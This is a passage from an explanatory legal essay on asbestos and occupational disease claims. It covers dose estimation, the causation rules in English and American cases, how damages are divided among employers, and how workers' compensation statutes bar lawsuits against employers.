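Each of these calculations depends on an estimate of the dose, often made decades after the work ended and without any measurements. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited* (2025) shows how experts make such estimates and how much they can differ.

Elaine Johnstone worked in the office of a garage from 1982 to 1989 and died of mesothelioma in 2019. The workshop was about eight yards from her door, across a yard. The garage admitted that its mechanics had used compressed air to blow asbestos dust out of brakes and clutches, and that this was a breach of duty. Under the relaxed English test of causation for mesothelioma, her husband had to show only that the garage had materially increased her risk.

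Most of the factual evidence came from a written statement by Raymond Russell, a mechanic who was too ill to attend the trial. He estimated that he had spent one day a week on brakes and clutches. The family's expert put his cumulative asbestos dose at 4.71 fibre-years, and the garage's expert put it at 1. Much of the difference came from how they interpreted "one day a week". The trial judge found that only part of that day's work had produced dust, and that his dose was 1 fibre-year or less.

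The experts then had to estimate what fraction of Russell's dose had reached Johnstone. The family's expert took off 90% for the distance and half of the remainder because the dust had travelled outdoors. That left 5% of Russell's exposure, or about 0.24 fibre-years out of 4.71. The garage's expert counted only the five to ten minutes a day that she might have spent crossing the yard, and estimated 0.001 to 0.002 fibre-years. The same range results if the air in the yard held a tenth of the dust that Russell breathed and she breathed it for five to ten minutes of an eight-hour day. The judge preferred the garage's estimate, which was less than a hundredth of the family's.

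The judge still had to decide whether such a small dose had materially increased Johnstone's risk. Everyone breathes in some asbestos from buildings and outdoor air, and he put her lifetime exposure from these sources at 0.046 fibre-years. Her husband's lawyers wanted him to compare the two exposures, while the garage wanted him to compare the risk of mesothelioma from each.

| | Comparing exposures | Comparing risks |
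|---|---|---|
| From the garage | 0.001 to 0.002 fibre-years | 0.022 deaths per 100,000 people |
| From other sources | 0.046 fibre-years | 50 deaths per 100,000 people |
| Increase | 2% to 4.3% | 0.04% |

The garage did not contest that an increase of 2% would be material, and the family accepted that 0.04% would not be, so the choice of method mattered a great deal. The results differ mainly because of the type of asbestos. Brake linings contained chrysotile. In 2000, Hodgson and Darnton pooled studies of heavily exposed workers and found that the other two main commercial types were about 100 and 500 times more likely than chrysotile to cause mesothelioma. Comparing exposures treats every fibre alike, whereas comparing risks allows for the weaker fibres in the garage and the mixture people breathe elsewhere.

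The judge compared the risks, found an increase of 0.1% or less, and dismissed the claim. The figure of 0.022 deaths is much less certain than it looks. The garage's expert reached it by applying Hodgson and Darnton's model to doses 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those in the underlying studies, and his own estimates ranged from 0.0006 to 0.22. In 2011 an HSE scientific committee had said that estimates of this kind were at best rough indicators, and the family's epidemiologist told the court that "you probably could get pretty much any answer you wanted" from them. The background figure was also doubtful. The garage's expert conceded at trial that it might be as low as 10 per 100,000, which, combined with his best estimate for the garage, would make the increase 0.22%.

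The Court of Appeal upheld the decision because the evidence entitled the judge to reach it, but expressly did not rule on whether his method was generally valid. It rejected a third method, in which a doctor would say whether the risk from the garage was medically insignificant in itself. For example, a worker might have a risk of 0.1 in 100,000 from ordinary air and 0.9 in 100,000 from an employer. A doctor could call both trivial, but the employer would have created nine times as much risk as ordinary air. The UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2025, according to the garage's solicitors, Weightmans, in *Supreme Court refuses permission to appeal in key mesothelioma case*.

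### When the employer never measured

Johnstone's husband also argued, relying on a rule from a case about noise, that the garage should not benefit from its own lack of records. In that case, Thomas Keefe had been a ship's cook for more than 35 years when a test in 2004 showed that noise had damaged his hearing. He died before his claim came to trial, and his widow lost at first but eventually won £3,000, as Manx Radio's *Steam Packet loses compensation battle* reported.

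In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co. Limited* (2010), the company had broken its duty to measure the noise on its ships, so there were no readings to show how loud they were. Keefe had left a fairly detailed account of the noise, while a captain had said in more general terms that the ships were not that noisy. The Court of Appeal held that an employer in this position risks a court finding against it on the facts, and that judges should view the worker's evidence "benevolently" and the employer's "critically". Lawyers call a conclusion that a court draws against a party because of missing evidence an adverse inference.

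*Lost in Time*, by the defence law firm Keoghs, reports that the Court of Appeal refused to extend the *Keefe* rule to help the worker in *Mackenzie v Alcoa*, a deafness claim over factory work in the 1960s and 1970s. The employer had no noise surveys to produce, but it might have carried some out and lost them. An engineer used readings from a comparable factory and concluded that the noise had not reached a negligent level. What a court infers from missing records depends partly on why they are missing and what other evidence there is.

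In *Johnstone*, the family wanted the judge to adopt their expert's much higher exposure figures because the garage had no air-monitoring records. The Court of Appeal refused, noting that the relevant regulations came into force only in March 1988, towards the end of Johnstone's employment, and that nobody had shown the dust was heavy enough to require the garage to keep any records for more than five years. It added that readings from the workshop would not have settled how much dust reached the office.

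*Johnstone* also involved no conflict between witnesses that the missing records could have resolved. Keefe's account conflicted with the captain's, but the main witness in *Johnstone* was Russell, whom the family had called, and the garage offered no factual evidence against him. The parties disputed how many hours of dust his "one day a week" represented. The Court of Appeal did not rule out adverse inferences about expert evidence altogether, but it would not use one to make the judge accept calculations that contradicted his own findings. *Keefe* can therefore help a worker whose account of the conditions is disputed, but someone still has to estimate the dose from that account.

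## Linking the disease to one employer among several, and dividing the damages

A worker who has proved that asbestos caused their disease may still be unable to prove whose asbestos it was. Suppose three firms each supplied a third of the dust and the worker developed mesothelioma. Under the but-for test, each firm can reply that the other two supplied most of the dust, so all three would escape liability.

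English judges have relaxed the test of causation for workers who had several employers, and American courts have reached similar results in other ways. Each relaxation has led to a dispute over how much each firm should pay, because a firm that may have caused only part of the harm, or none, will object to paying for all of it.

### Dust that makes the disease worse

Wardlaw, a steel dresser at a Scottish foundry, breathed silica dust from a pneumatic hammer and from swing grinders. His employer was at fault only for the dust from the grinders, because nobody knew of a practicable way to extract the dust from the hammer. He developed pneumoconiosis, a scarring of the lungs, and could not show that he would have stayed well without the grinders.

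He won in the House of Lords in *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956). Lord Reid reasoned that the disease came from all the dust together, so Wardlaw needed to show only that the grinders had "materially contributed" to it, meaning that their contribution was more than negligible. This material contribution test suits a divisible disease. The Court of Appeal later explained that Wardlaw did not need statistics to show that the grinders had contributed, because more dust meant a worse disease.

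The UK Supreme Court pointed out that the foundry paid for the whole disease only because it had not argued for a reduction. Later defendants did argue for one. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan (Hull) Ltd* (2000), a marine fitter with asbestosis had worked around asbestos for nearly forty years, about half of them with the firm he sued. The Court of Appeal held that the firm was liable only for the part of the disease it had caused. The trial judge had cut the damages by a quarter, though time alone might have justified a cut of half. The Court of Appeal let this stand, although it thought the figure generous to the worker.

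Courts often have to divide damages by time worked at each firm because nobody measured the dust, but time can be a poor substitute for dose. Suppose a man spends ten years at one firm in air with 2 asbestos fibres per millilitre, and ten years at another in air with 6. His doses are 20 and 60 fibre-years. If the damages for his asbestosis are £100,000, the first firm owes £50,000 when they are divided by time and £25,000 when they are divided by dose.

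### From contribution to risk

McGhee worked in dusty brick kilns for the National Coal Board. There were no showers, so he cycled home caked in sweat and brick dust, and he developed dermatitis. The Board was at fault for not providing showers, but not for the dust in the kilns. The doctors agreed that staying unwashed had raised his risk, but could not explain how or say by how much.

In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), Lord Reid saw two possible explanations for the dermatitis. If many small abrasions had to build up before the skin became diseased, the ride home had contributed to the dermatitis and McGhee would win under *Bonnington*. If the disease started at a single abrasion, the ride had only given it more places to start. Lord Reid leaned towards the first explanation but could not treat it as proved. The House of Lords nevertheless found for McGhee. Lord Reid wrote that,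 from a practical viewpoint, he saw "no substantial difference" between materially increasing the risk of an injury and materially contributing to it.

Taken literally, that would let almost anyone sue over an increased risk that might have led to an injury. The House of Lords set a boundary in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). A premature baby had received too much oxygen in hospital and developed an eye disease that can cause blindness. Excess oxygen was one possible cause, but the baby also had four other conditions that doctors linked to the disease. The judges held that the extra risk from the oxygen was not enough. They adopted an earlier judge's statement, which the House of Lords quoted again in *Barker*, that the hospital's failure to control the oxygen did not help to show which of the five possible causes had harmed the baby.

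The claims of Fairchild, Fox and Matthews, which failed in the Court of Appeal in 2001, were closer to McGhee's than to the baby's. Everyone accepted that asbestos had caused the three men's mesothelioma, and the only doubt was which employer's asbestos had done so. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords held that a claimant in this position could win by proving that an employer had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham acknowledged that an employer might pay for harm it had not caused, but thought it far worse to leave the victims with nothing. He added that, under the ordinary rule, an employer could make itself immune from mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom earlier employers had heavily exposed.

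The law lords each described the limits of the new exception differently, and later cases adjusted them. Its main preconditions are now these:

- The defendant breached a duty to protect the claimant from the hazard.
- The breach materially increased the risk that this particular claimant would develop the disease.
- The claimant has developed the disease. Nobody can sue under the exception for the risk alone.
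- The agent that caused the disease is the one to which the defendant exposed the claimant, or one that works in substantially the same way.
- Medical science cannot establish whose exposure caused the disease.

Lord Bingham's original version was narrower. It covered only workers for whom every possible source of asbestos involved an employer's breach of duty, a condition that lasted four years.

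### Paying a share or paying everything

When several wrongdoers are liable, either of two rules can determine how much each one pays. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can recover the whole sum from any one of them. That wrongdoer may then seek contributions from the others, but it bears their shares if they have no money. Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share, and the claimant bears the loss if some cannot pay.

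English law ordinarily applies joint and several liability to an indivisible injury. The issue in *Barker v Corus* (2006) was whether it should also apply under the *Fairchild* exception. Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one firm in 1958, for about six months in 1962 at a steel company that later became part of Corus, and for at least three short periods as a self-employed plasterer. He died of mesothelioma in 1996. The 1958 firm was insolvent and had no traceable insurer. The trial judge held Corus liable for the full damages, less 20% because Barker had failed to protect himself while self-employed.

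The House of Lords agreed that the exception applied even though Barker had caused some of the exposure himself. But it ruled that Corus should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that *Fairchild* made an employer liable for creating a risk, so the risk was the damage. The chance of causing mesothelioma could be divided among employers even though the disease itself could not. He compared the employers to people who buy different numbers of tickets in a raffle. Judges could calculate each share from the length of exposure, adjusted for its intensity and the type of asbestos.

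Lord Rodger, who had also sat in *Fairchild*, dissented. The families in that case had sued over a disease and two deaths, not over a risk, and he thought his colleagues were "not so much reinterpreting as rewriting" the earlier decisions. Even Corus's barrister had declined to argue that the damage was the risk. Lord Rodger was more accurate about the history, since Lord Bingham had written in 2002 that it was just to treat the exposure as a material contribution to the disease. Lord Hoffmann had the stronger argument about fairness. He thought a firm could reasonably object to paying in full for an injury it only may have caused, though hardly for one it certainly caused.

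A linked appeal concerned Patterson, who died at 93 and had breathed asbestos at four firms, all in breach of duty. Two of the firms and their insurers were insolvent, and those two firms accounted for 83.22% of the period of exposure. If his claim was worth £100,000, his family could collect all of it from either of the other two firms under joint and several liability, but only £16,780 from the two together under proportionate liability.

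Parliament reversed this result within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for mesothelioma because they increased the risk of it is liable for all the damages, jointly and severally with any others responsible. A firm that pays can still seek contributions from the others, and a court can reduce the award if the worker was also at fault. The Act covers no other disease, so the proportionate rule in *Barker* still applies to other diseases that fall within the exception.

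*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) tested how far an employer's liability extends under *Fairchild* and the Act together. Enid Costello died of mesothelioma. Greif was her only known source of asbestos at work, and the trial judge found that its dust had added just 18% to the asbestos she breathed from the general atmosphere. Greif argued that Costello's daughter had to show that it had at least doubled her mother's exposure. An 18% increase means a probability of only about 15% that Greif's asbestos caused the disease.

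The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument and held Greif liable for the full damages. An increase in risk had to be material but did not have to reach any such threshold. Greif had no other wrongdoer from whom to seek a contribution. An employer can still avoid liability if its asbestos added very little, as the garage did in *Johnstone*.

### Lung cancer and six defendants

In James Heneghan's case in 2016, the Court of Appeal considered for the first time whether to apply the exception to a lung cancer that any of several employers might have caused. Both sides accepted that asbestos had probably caused the cancer, but the six defendants were responsible for only 46.9 of his 133 fibre-years of exposure. The High Court recorded doses from individual defendants of 3.3 to 13.4 fibre-years, well short of the 25 at which the risk roughly doubles. Dr Rudd, the family's medical expert, accepted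 that Heneghan would probably still have developed cancer if any one of the six had never employed him, so the family could not satisfy the but-for test against any of them.

Unusually, the firms then argued that the *Fairchild* exception applied to them, and the family argued that it did not. Because the 2006 Act does not cover lung cancer, liability under the exception would be proportionate, and the six firms would together pay 35.2% of £175,000, or £61,600. If each firm had instead materially contributed to the cancer itself, as in *Bonnington*, each would be liable for the full £175,000.

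Rudd testified that a lung cell goes through a series of mutations before it becomes cancerous, and that asbestos promotes this process in several ways. Because large numbers of fibres are involved, he thought it very likely that some had come from each employer. Dr Moore-Gillon, the firms' expert, agreed that each employer had added to the risk but said it did not follow that each had added to the cancer. Doctors could not determine how many fibres had been involved or where they had come from.

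A rough calculation shows why the number of fibres matters. The experts agreed that a cancer of this kind requires four to seven stages of mutation. Suppose there were seven, each caused by a single fibre drawn at random from the total dose. The chance that at least one fibre came from a firm with a 2.5% share is 1 − 0.975⁷, or 16%. For the firm with 10.1%, the chance is 53%. If 28 fibres each played a separate part, the chance would pass 50% even for the smallest firm. Rudd's conclusion could therefore be right, but only if many fibres were involved.

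The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both rejected it. They reasoned that a court can know that each source of dust contributed to a divisible disease such as silicosis, whereas a lung cancer may start without any contribution from a particular source. The Court of Appeal regarded Rudd's view as an inference from epidemiology, which showed only how much each firm had added to the risk. Rudd had agreed that no doctor could trace a particular change in a cell to one employer's fibre.

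The court also said that if the family's argument were right, the claimants in *Fairchild* could have won under *Bonnington* and would not have needed an exception. This is less convincing, because Rudd had given evidence in *Fairchild* too, and he told a judge in a later case that scientists had since learned much more about how cancers develop and that, if asked again, he would say every source had probably contributed. A decision from 2002 cannot show that he was wrong about the biology. But the family had to prove its case against each firm, and it had no evidence of how many fibres had contributed to the cancer.

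The exception therefore applied, and the family received £61,600, which works out at £4,375 from the smallest contributor and £17,675 from the largest. The exception covered only doubt about whose asbestos was responsible. Lord Hoffmann had said in *Barker* that it would not cover doubt about whether asbestos or smoking had caused a lung cancer, because the two work differently. Heneghan's family could rely on it only because smoking had already been ruled out as the sole explanation on the ordinary standard of proof.

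One employer the family had not sued, W Blackwell, was responsible for 56% of the asbestos exposure. The trial judge thought that a share above half would have been enough to prove a claim against Blackwell on ordinary principles. Blackwell would then have been liable for the whole £175,000. The Court of Appeal left the point open. If the judge was right, a firm's liability for a lung cancer rises from just under half the damages to all of them once its share of the exposure passes 50%.

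### American tests

American workers face the same difficulty, but they usually sue the makers of asbestos products, because the exclusive remedy rule generally prevents them from suing their employers. A shipyard worker may have breathed dust from dozens of brands.

In *Lohrmann v. Pittsburgh Corning Corp.* (1986), a pipefitter who had worked at a Baltimore shipyard from 1940 to 1979 sued nineteen companies over his asbestosis. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required evidence that he had regularly come into contact with a specific product, over an extended period, close to where he worked. He had come across Pittsburgh Corning's pipe covering on only ten to fifteen occasions, each lasting one to eight hours, and the court held that this was too little.

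Many courts have adopted this test of frequency, regularity and proximity as a first requirement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The law firm Goldberg Segalla (2021) reported that the Fourth Circuit was still applying it 35 years later, in a claim about a man whose office was roughly 200 feet from a production plant. The test is practical because a workmate can describe who used which product and where, but it does not measure how much of the worker's total dose came from that product.

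In California, a claimant can link a cancer to one company's asbestos by showing that its fibres were a substantial factor in the total dose, and so in the risk. The claimant need not show that those fibres were among the ones that started the cancer. The Supreme Court of California held this in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997). Charles Rutherford worked at a naval shipyard for 40 years, smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for at least 30, and died of lung cancer in 1988. Some of the dust below decks came from Kaylo, an insulation product that Owens-Illinois made until 1958. Despite the word "substantial", the court required only a contribution that was more than "negligible or theoretical".

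This is close to the *Fairchild* exception, though the California court said it was explaining the ordinary rules. The court refused to go further and make each company prove that its product had not caused the disease. In an earlier case, a California court had placed that burden on two hunters who fired carelessly, when the victim could not tell whose shot had hit him. But asbestos had hundreds of suppliers, many of whom would not be in court, and their products differed greatly in how dangerous they were. The judges saw no need to shift the burden of proof, because most claimants could meet the test the court had just set out.

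The jury put Owens-Illinois's share of the fault at 1.2%. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses but proportionate liability to other harm, such as grief. The family's financial losses came to $278,510 and its other losses to $280,000. After adjustments for settlements with other defendants, Owens-Illinois had to pay $177,047 (nearly 64%) for the financial losses and $2,160 (less than 1%) for the rest.

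Texas requires much more. Timothy Bostic learned at 40 that he had mesothelioma and died the next year. From age five he had helped his father with building jobs, mixing and sanding a compound for filling the joints between plasterboard panels. His father said he nearly always used Georgia-Pacific's brand, which contained asbestos until 1977. Bostic was also exposed to asbestos at a glass factory, where he worked for three summers, and in several other places. The jury attributed 75% of the causation to Georgia-Pacific and 25% to the glass company, and the trial court awarded about $11.6 million, including punitive damages.

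In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation* (2014), the Supreme Court of Texas upheld a decision to overturn the award. It agreed that the family did not have to meet the but-for test, which hardly anyone exposed to several sources could do. But it required an estimate of the dose from Georgia-Pacific's product and scientific proof that this dose had more than doubled Bostic's risk. Even a doubling might not be enough if another source had raised the risk 10,000 times. The family's experts had not estimated his total dose from the compound, and had testified that each exposure above the level in ordinary air was a cause of the disease.

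The majority thought this would make a company liable whenever its product had "crossed paths" with the claimant. It also found the theory illogical, because the amount of asbestos in ordinary air varies from place to place. A person who breathed 20 units from the air alone would have no claim, while a person who breathed 5 from the air and 2 from a product could blame the manufacturer. The majority quoted an earlier judge's remark that law "lags science; it does not lead it".

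Three of the nine judges dissented. In her dissent in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation*, Lehrmann replied that the family's lawyer had expressly disowned the theory that any exposure is enough. One expert had put Bostic's exposure from the compound at ten to twenty times the average background level. Lehrmann accepted a doubling of risk as one way to prove that a substance caused a disease. But the Texas court had taken that test from *Havner*, where only one company made the drug, so nobody had to decide between sources. She thought it made no sense to apply the test to each of several companies separately.

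She imagined a claimant whose disease was 75% due to company A's toxin and 25% due to company B's, when neither exposure alone had doubled the risk. For example, if the background risk is 1 and A adds 0.9 and B adds 0.3, the two exposures together raise the relative risk to 2.2, so the toxin probably caused the disease. But A's product alone raises it only to 1.9, and B's to 1.3. Both companies would escape liability, although A supplied three-quarters of the added risk.

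The majority had no good answer to that example, but its argument about Bostic's own evidence was stronger. His father remembered using the compound "many, many" times, but could name only one job on which he had definitely used Georgia-Pacific's brand, and could not recall whether his son had been there for the plasterboard work. Lehrmann would have let the jury judge whether the exposure was substantial compared with the others. That approach avoids the gap between A and B, but lets juries decide with very little information about dose.

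Heneghan's exposure figures illustrate how much these rules differ. The table shows what the six firms would owe together under each rule, assuming total damages of £175,000.

| Rule | What the family must prove against each firm | What the six firms owe |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | The cancer would probably not have happened without that firm | Nothing |
| English exception, lung cancer | A material increase in risk | £61,600 |
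| English exception, if the disease had been mesothelioma | A material increase in risk | £175,000 |
| California (*Rutherford*) | A more than negligible part of the total dose | Up to all of the financial loss, and their shares of the rest |
| Texas (*Bostic*) | More than a doubled risk | Nothing |

The Texas result follows from the doses. On the highest Helsinki estimate, 13.4 fibre-years give a relative risk of about 1.5.

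### Liability for harm that another firm may have caused

The objection to *Fairchild* is that it takes money from firms without proof that they hurt anyone. Lord Rodger admitted that the rule involves "rough justice", but answered that the ordinary rule is just as rough, because it may let a firm that did cause the disease escape liability.

The objection is much weaker if each firm pays only a share. Suppose ten equally careless firms each supplied a tenth of the asbestos behind 100 cases of mesothelioma, so that each probably caused about ten cases. No firm would pay anything under the but-for test, but under proportionate liability each would pay a tenth of the damages in all 100 cases, which comes to the cost of ten. A firm would often pay people it had not harmed, but its total bill would be about right.

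American courts had already used this reasoning for DES, a drug for pregnant women that injured their daughters years later. About 300 companies had made it, and few daughters could find out which one had supplied their mothers. Courts in California and New York let them claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Lord Hoffmann relied on these cases in *Barker*.

Joint and several liability can produce a very different total. If nine of the ten firms have disappeared, the last one pays for all 100 cases. Lord Hoffmann noted that in American asbestos litigation, liability had tended to fall on solvent companies that had played a very small part. Parliament accepted this for mesothelioma because the dying worker would otherwise bear the missing shares. That choice is reasonable when every firm broke its duty, as the firms in Patterson's case had.

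Making one employer pay full damages is harder to defend in a case like Costello's. The main alternative to Greif's asbestos was the asbestos in ordinary air, for which nobody was being sued. Among 100 people with her exposure and her disease, the general atmosphere would account for about 85 cases and Greif for about 15, yet Greif would have to pay all 100 people in full. The usual defence of *Fairchild* is that employers at fault would otherwise escape liability. That justifies making Greif pay something, since under the but-for test it would not be liable for any of its 15 cases, but it doesn't justify making Greif pay for the other 85. The proportionate rule in *Barker*, which still governs lung cancer, would have given Costello's family about 15% of the damages.

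## Workers' compensation as a bar to suing the employer

Edwin Matthews and the family of James Heneghan could sue former employers because British law lets a sick worker go to court as well as claim industrial injuries benefit from the state. In most of the United States, the exclusive remedy rule would have barred both lawsuits, however strong the evidence, and the claimants would have had to apply for workers' compensation instead.

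### Benefits in exchange for the right to sue

American states adopted workers' compensation in the early twentieth century because both workers and employers disliked the lawsuits it replaced. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court recounted in *Herold v. University of Pittsburgh* (January 2025) how hard those lawsuits were to win. The worker had to prove negligence and overcome three defences: that the worker had accepted the job's risks by taking it, that a fellow employee was to blame, and that the worker had also been careless. Few injured workers sued, but some of those who won received large sums, which employers found hard to predict and expensive to insure against.

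Under the new statutes, workers gave up the right to sue, and with it any damages for pain and suffering, in exchange for benefits that did not depend on fault. American judges call this the "grand bargain". The US Supreme Court upheld New York's version in 1917 but doubted whether a state could abolish the right to sue without putting something adequate in its place.

The exchange suits a fall from a scaffold, because everyone knows when it happened and that it happened at work. Diseases were harder to fit in, and Pennsylvania's original act of 1915 left them out. In his dissent from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's decision in *Herold*, Justice Wecht quoted a historical explanation that making a blameless employer pay for illness seemed "much more radical and precedent-breaking" than making it pay for accidents. In 1937 the legislature added some diseases, but it allowed nothing for partial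 disability from silicosis or asbestosis and capped the total for those diseases at $3,600. Coal companies challenged that law in court, and a separate Occupational Disease Act replaced it in 1939.

Benefits mainly replace lost earnings, so they can leave out much of what a court would compensate. One Pennsylvania worker lost his senses of smell and taste but did not lose any wages. He received nothing for the loss and still could not sue his employer.

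### Deadlines counted from the last exposure

Some states pay benefits for a disease only if it disables or kills the worker within a fixed period after the last exposure, or after the last job that involved it. The judges in *Herold* and in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Martin v. Goodrich Corp* (2025) quoted these examples:

| State and disease | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Iowa, most diseases | 1 year |
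| Iowa, lung scarring from dust | 3 years |
| Illinois, most diseases | 2 years |
| Illinois, diseases from asbestos or silica dust | 3 years |
| Pennsylvania, Occupational Disease Act | 4 years |
| Pennsylvania, Workers' Compensation Act | 300 weeks (about 5¾ years) |

A worker who leaves an asbestos job at 35 and develops mesothelioma at 70 misses every deadline in the table.

Workers and employers also dispute whether a disease is occupational. William Herold, a stationary engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, worked around asbestos from 1976 to 2004. Doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma in 2019, and he died in 2022. The university argued that mesothelioma was an occupational disease and might count as asbestosis, which the 1939 act exempts from the four-year limit. Herold's executor argued that it was neither.

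A disease outside the act would also be outside its ban on lawsuits, so Herold's executor argued that the act did not cover his disease, and the employer argued that it did. To qualify, a disease must be peculiar to the worker's industry and not common among the general population. The executor pointed out that many products outside Herold's trade contain asbestos. The court held that mesothelioma was an occupational disease but distinct from asbestosis. The act therefore covered Herold's illness but provided no compensation for it, because he had died more than four years after leaving the job.

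### Concealing the illness

Reba Rudkin started work at Johns-Manville's asbestos plant in Pittsburg, California, in February 1946 and stayed for 29 years. He later sued the company, alleging that it had known since 1924 that asbestos was dangerous but had told him it was safe. He also alleged that the company knew the dust had made him ill and hid this from him, from the state and from the doctors it had hired to examine him, so that he went without treatment and kept working in the dust. He died of lung cancer before the courts decided whether he could sue.

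In *Johns-Manville Products Corp. v. Superior Court* (1980), the California Supreme Court took these allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, and divided the claim in two. Rudkin could not sue over the original disease, even if the company had lied to him about asbestos. The court held that his only extra remedy was a state law that raised a worker's benefits by half, up to $10,000, for an employer's serious and wilful misconduct. Justice Mosk reasoned that employers quite often know of a danger and fail to warn anyone, so allowing a lawsuit for every such failure would turn many compensation cases into disputes about what the employer had known.

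But Rudkin could sue for the worsening of his disease after the company had discovered it and had not told him. Mosk found it "inconceivable" that anyone taking the job would have agreed to give up that right. Lawyers call this the fraudulent concealment exception, and California wrote it into statute in 1982.

In a law journal comment, *Johns-Manville Products Corp. v. Superior Court*, Olson (1981) argued that workers should also be able to sue over the original disease if the employer actively concealed the hazard. On Rudkin's account, concealing the hazard did at least as much harm as concealing the illness, since it kept him in the dust from the beginning. The existing exception is most useful to people with a divisible disease such as asbestosis, who can claim for the damage that further dust did after the concealment. It does not help a worker whose mesothelioma appears thirty years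 after leaving the job, because the employer had no illness to conceal.

Jim Foster repaired copying machines for Xerox for 11 years. He said that a drum inside the machines contained arsenic, and that he had reported symptoms to his supervisor in 1978 and 1981. He learned that he had arsenic poisoning only in December 1982, from his own doctor. Xerox argued that it had not concealed anything because it had not lied to him. In *Foster v. Xerox Corp* (1985), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that silence was enough to count as concealment, because an employer that knows a worker has caught a disease from the job must tell them. The employer must know about the disease itself, so Foster's reports of symptoms to his supervisor were not enough. His claim survived because he had also alleged, in general terms, that Xerox knew arsenic was making him ill.

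This requirement defeated the claims of four office workers at a Hughes Aircraft site in Fullerton, California. They worked about 50 feet from a manufacturing department and began to have headaches, chest pain and trouble breathing in 1992. They alleged that Hughes had known since 1987 that its degreasing chemicals irritated workers at another plant, and that 291 employees in two Fullerton buildings had complained of similar symptoms by 1993. In *Hughes Aircraft Co. v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Court of Appeal ruled that Hughes could not have concealed the four women's injuries because it first heard of them from the women themselves. It was not enough to show that Hughes knew the building was dangerous or should have known that people were ill.

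The trial judge in *Hughes* had seen the problem with this. Workers always learn of their own symptoms first, but they may never find out that a chemical caused them. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Foster*, where the worker had reported his symptoms too. A more recent case suggests that reporting symptoms does not always end a claim. *Chavez v. Alco Harvesting, LLC* (2024), a note by the law firm Proskauer, says a California appeal court let a family sue over a COVID-19 death although the man had told his employer he was ill. But an employer's knowledge of the hazard is still not enough on its own to let a worker sue. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reported a 2019 ruling against a worker whose employer allegedly knew that lead in its plant was a risk.

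In his dissent in *Johns-Manville*, Justice Clark warned that employers would abandon medical checks, because an employer that finds a disease and says nothing may be sued, while one that never looks avoids that risk. The danger is smaller than he suggested, since an employer can avoid the lawsuit by telling the worker. But *Hughes* requires actual knowledge, which makes ignorance a good defence. Legal duties to examine workers, such as the federal rules on asbestos, limit how far an employer can rely on that defence.

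### When an employer knows that someone will fall ill

Pennsylvania is unusual in barring lawsuits even against employers that injure workers on purpose. Washington's statute lets a worker sue over an injury that results from the employer's "deliberate intention". In 1995 the state's supreme court applied this to Boeing, which had put a new resin into production after seeing it sicken the workers who tested it. The court required proof that the employer knew an injury was certain and wilfully disregarded that knowledge.

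No asbestos worker could meet this test, because some people stay healthy even after heavy exposure. The court confirmed this in another case against Boeing in 2014, by five votes to four. An article published by the King County Bar Association praised the decision for keeping Washington in line with "the clear majority rule nationwide".

An employer can be almost sure that some of its workers will become ill from their work without knowing whether any particular worker will. Suppose 200 people each have an independent 5% chance of developing a disease from their work. About ten will probably fall ill, and the chance that nobody does is 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000.

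In *Cockrum v. C.H. Murphy/Clark-Ullman, Inc.* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court overruled its 2014 decision. Jeffrey Cockrum worked at an Alcoa aluminium plant from 1967 to 1997 and tested samples for asbestos without protective gear. He developed mesothelioma in 2022. Alcoa's medical checks had found signs of asbestos disease among its employees from at least 1953. The judges observed that under the old rule, an employer could have made its staff smoke two packs of cigarettes a day without being liable for their cancers. The majority held that to sue the employer over a latent disease, a worker need show only that the employer knew disease was virtually certain and wilfully disregarded this. Symptoms among similar workers are one form of evidence.

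Justice Madsen argued in dissent that the legislature had left the exception unchanged for over a century and should decide whether to widen it. The ruling again raises Clark's worry about medical checks, since much of the evidence against Alcoa came from its own checks.

### Suing after the deadline for benefits

Most workers with a latent disease cannot prove concealment or near certainty. In Pennsylvania and Illinois, some can now sue without proving either, because the deadline for benefits has passed.

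According to the trade news site WorkCompCentral, John Tooey sold asbestos products for Ferro Engineering from 1964 to 1982 and developed mesothelioma in December 2007. Pennsylvania's 300-week period had ended almost twenty years earlier. Another Ferro employee, a shipping clerk and product tester named Folta, learned that he had mesothelioma more than 40 years after he left the company. Illinois law gave him 25 years from his last exposure to claim benefits for an asbestos disease, so his deadline had also passed. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed Tooey's lawsuit in *Tooey v. AK Steel Corp.* (2013), but Illinois's highest court rejected Folta's in 2015.

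The Pennsylvania decision depended partly on the meaning of "it" in the statute, which provides that when an occupational disease is the basis for compensation, "it shall apply only" to disability or death within 300 weeks. The court took "it" to mean the whole act, so neither the benefits nor the ban on lawsuits applied to a later illness. The court added that the legislature could not have intended to leave people with the most serious diseases without any remedy. In *Herold*, it reached the same result under the 1939 act, which is worded differently, so Herold's executor could sue the university.

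In Folta's case, the Illinois court held that the act still covered his disease and barred a lawsuit over it, even though he could no longer claim benefits. The judges acknowledged the "harsh result" but left any change to the legislature. In May 2019, the legislature changed the law to let workers and their families sue whenever a statute of repose prevents them from receiving benefits.

Rodney Martin worked for the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich from 1966 to 2012, and until 1974 his work exposed him to vinyl chloride, a chemical linked to a rare liver cancer. Doctors diagnosed him with that cancer in December 2019, and he died in July 2020. The 25-year limit in Folta's case was for asbestos, so it did not apply to Martin. Under the rule that did apply, a disease must disable the worker within two years of the last exposure, so his right to benefits had ended in 1976. His widow sued Goodrich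 in 2021.

Goodrich argued that the two-year rule was only a condition for receiving benefits, not a statute of repose, so the 2019 law did not apply. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in *Martin* because the two years run whether or not the worker knows of any illness.

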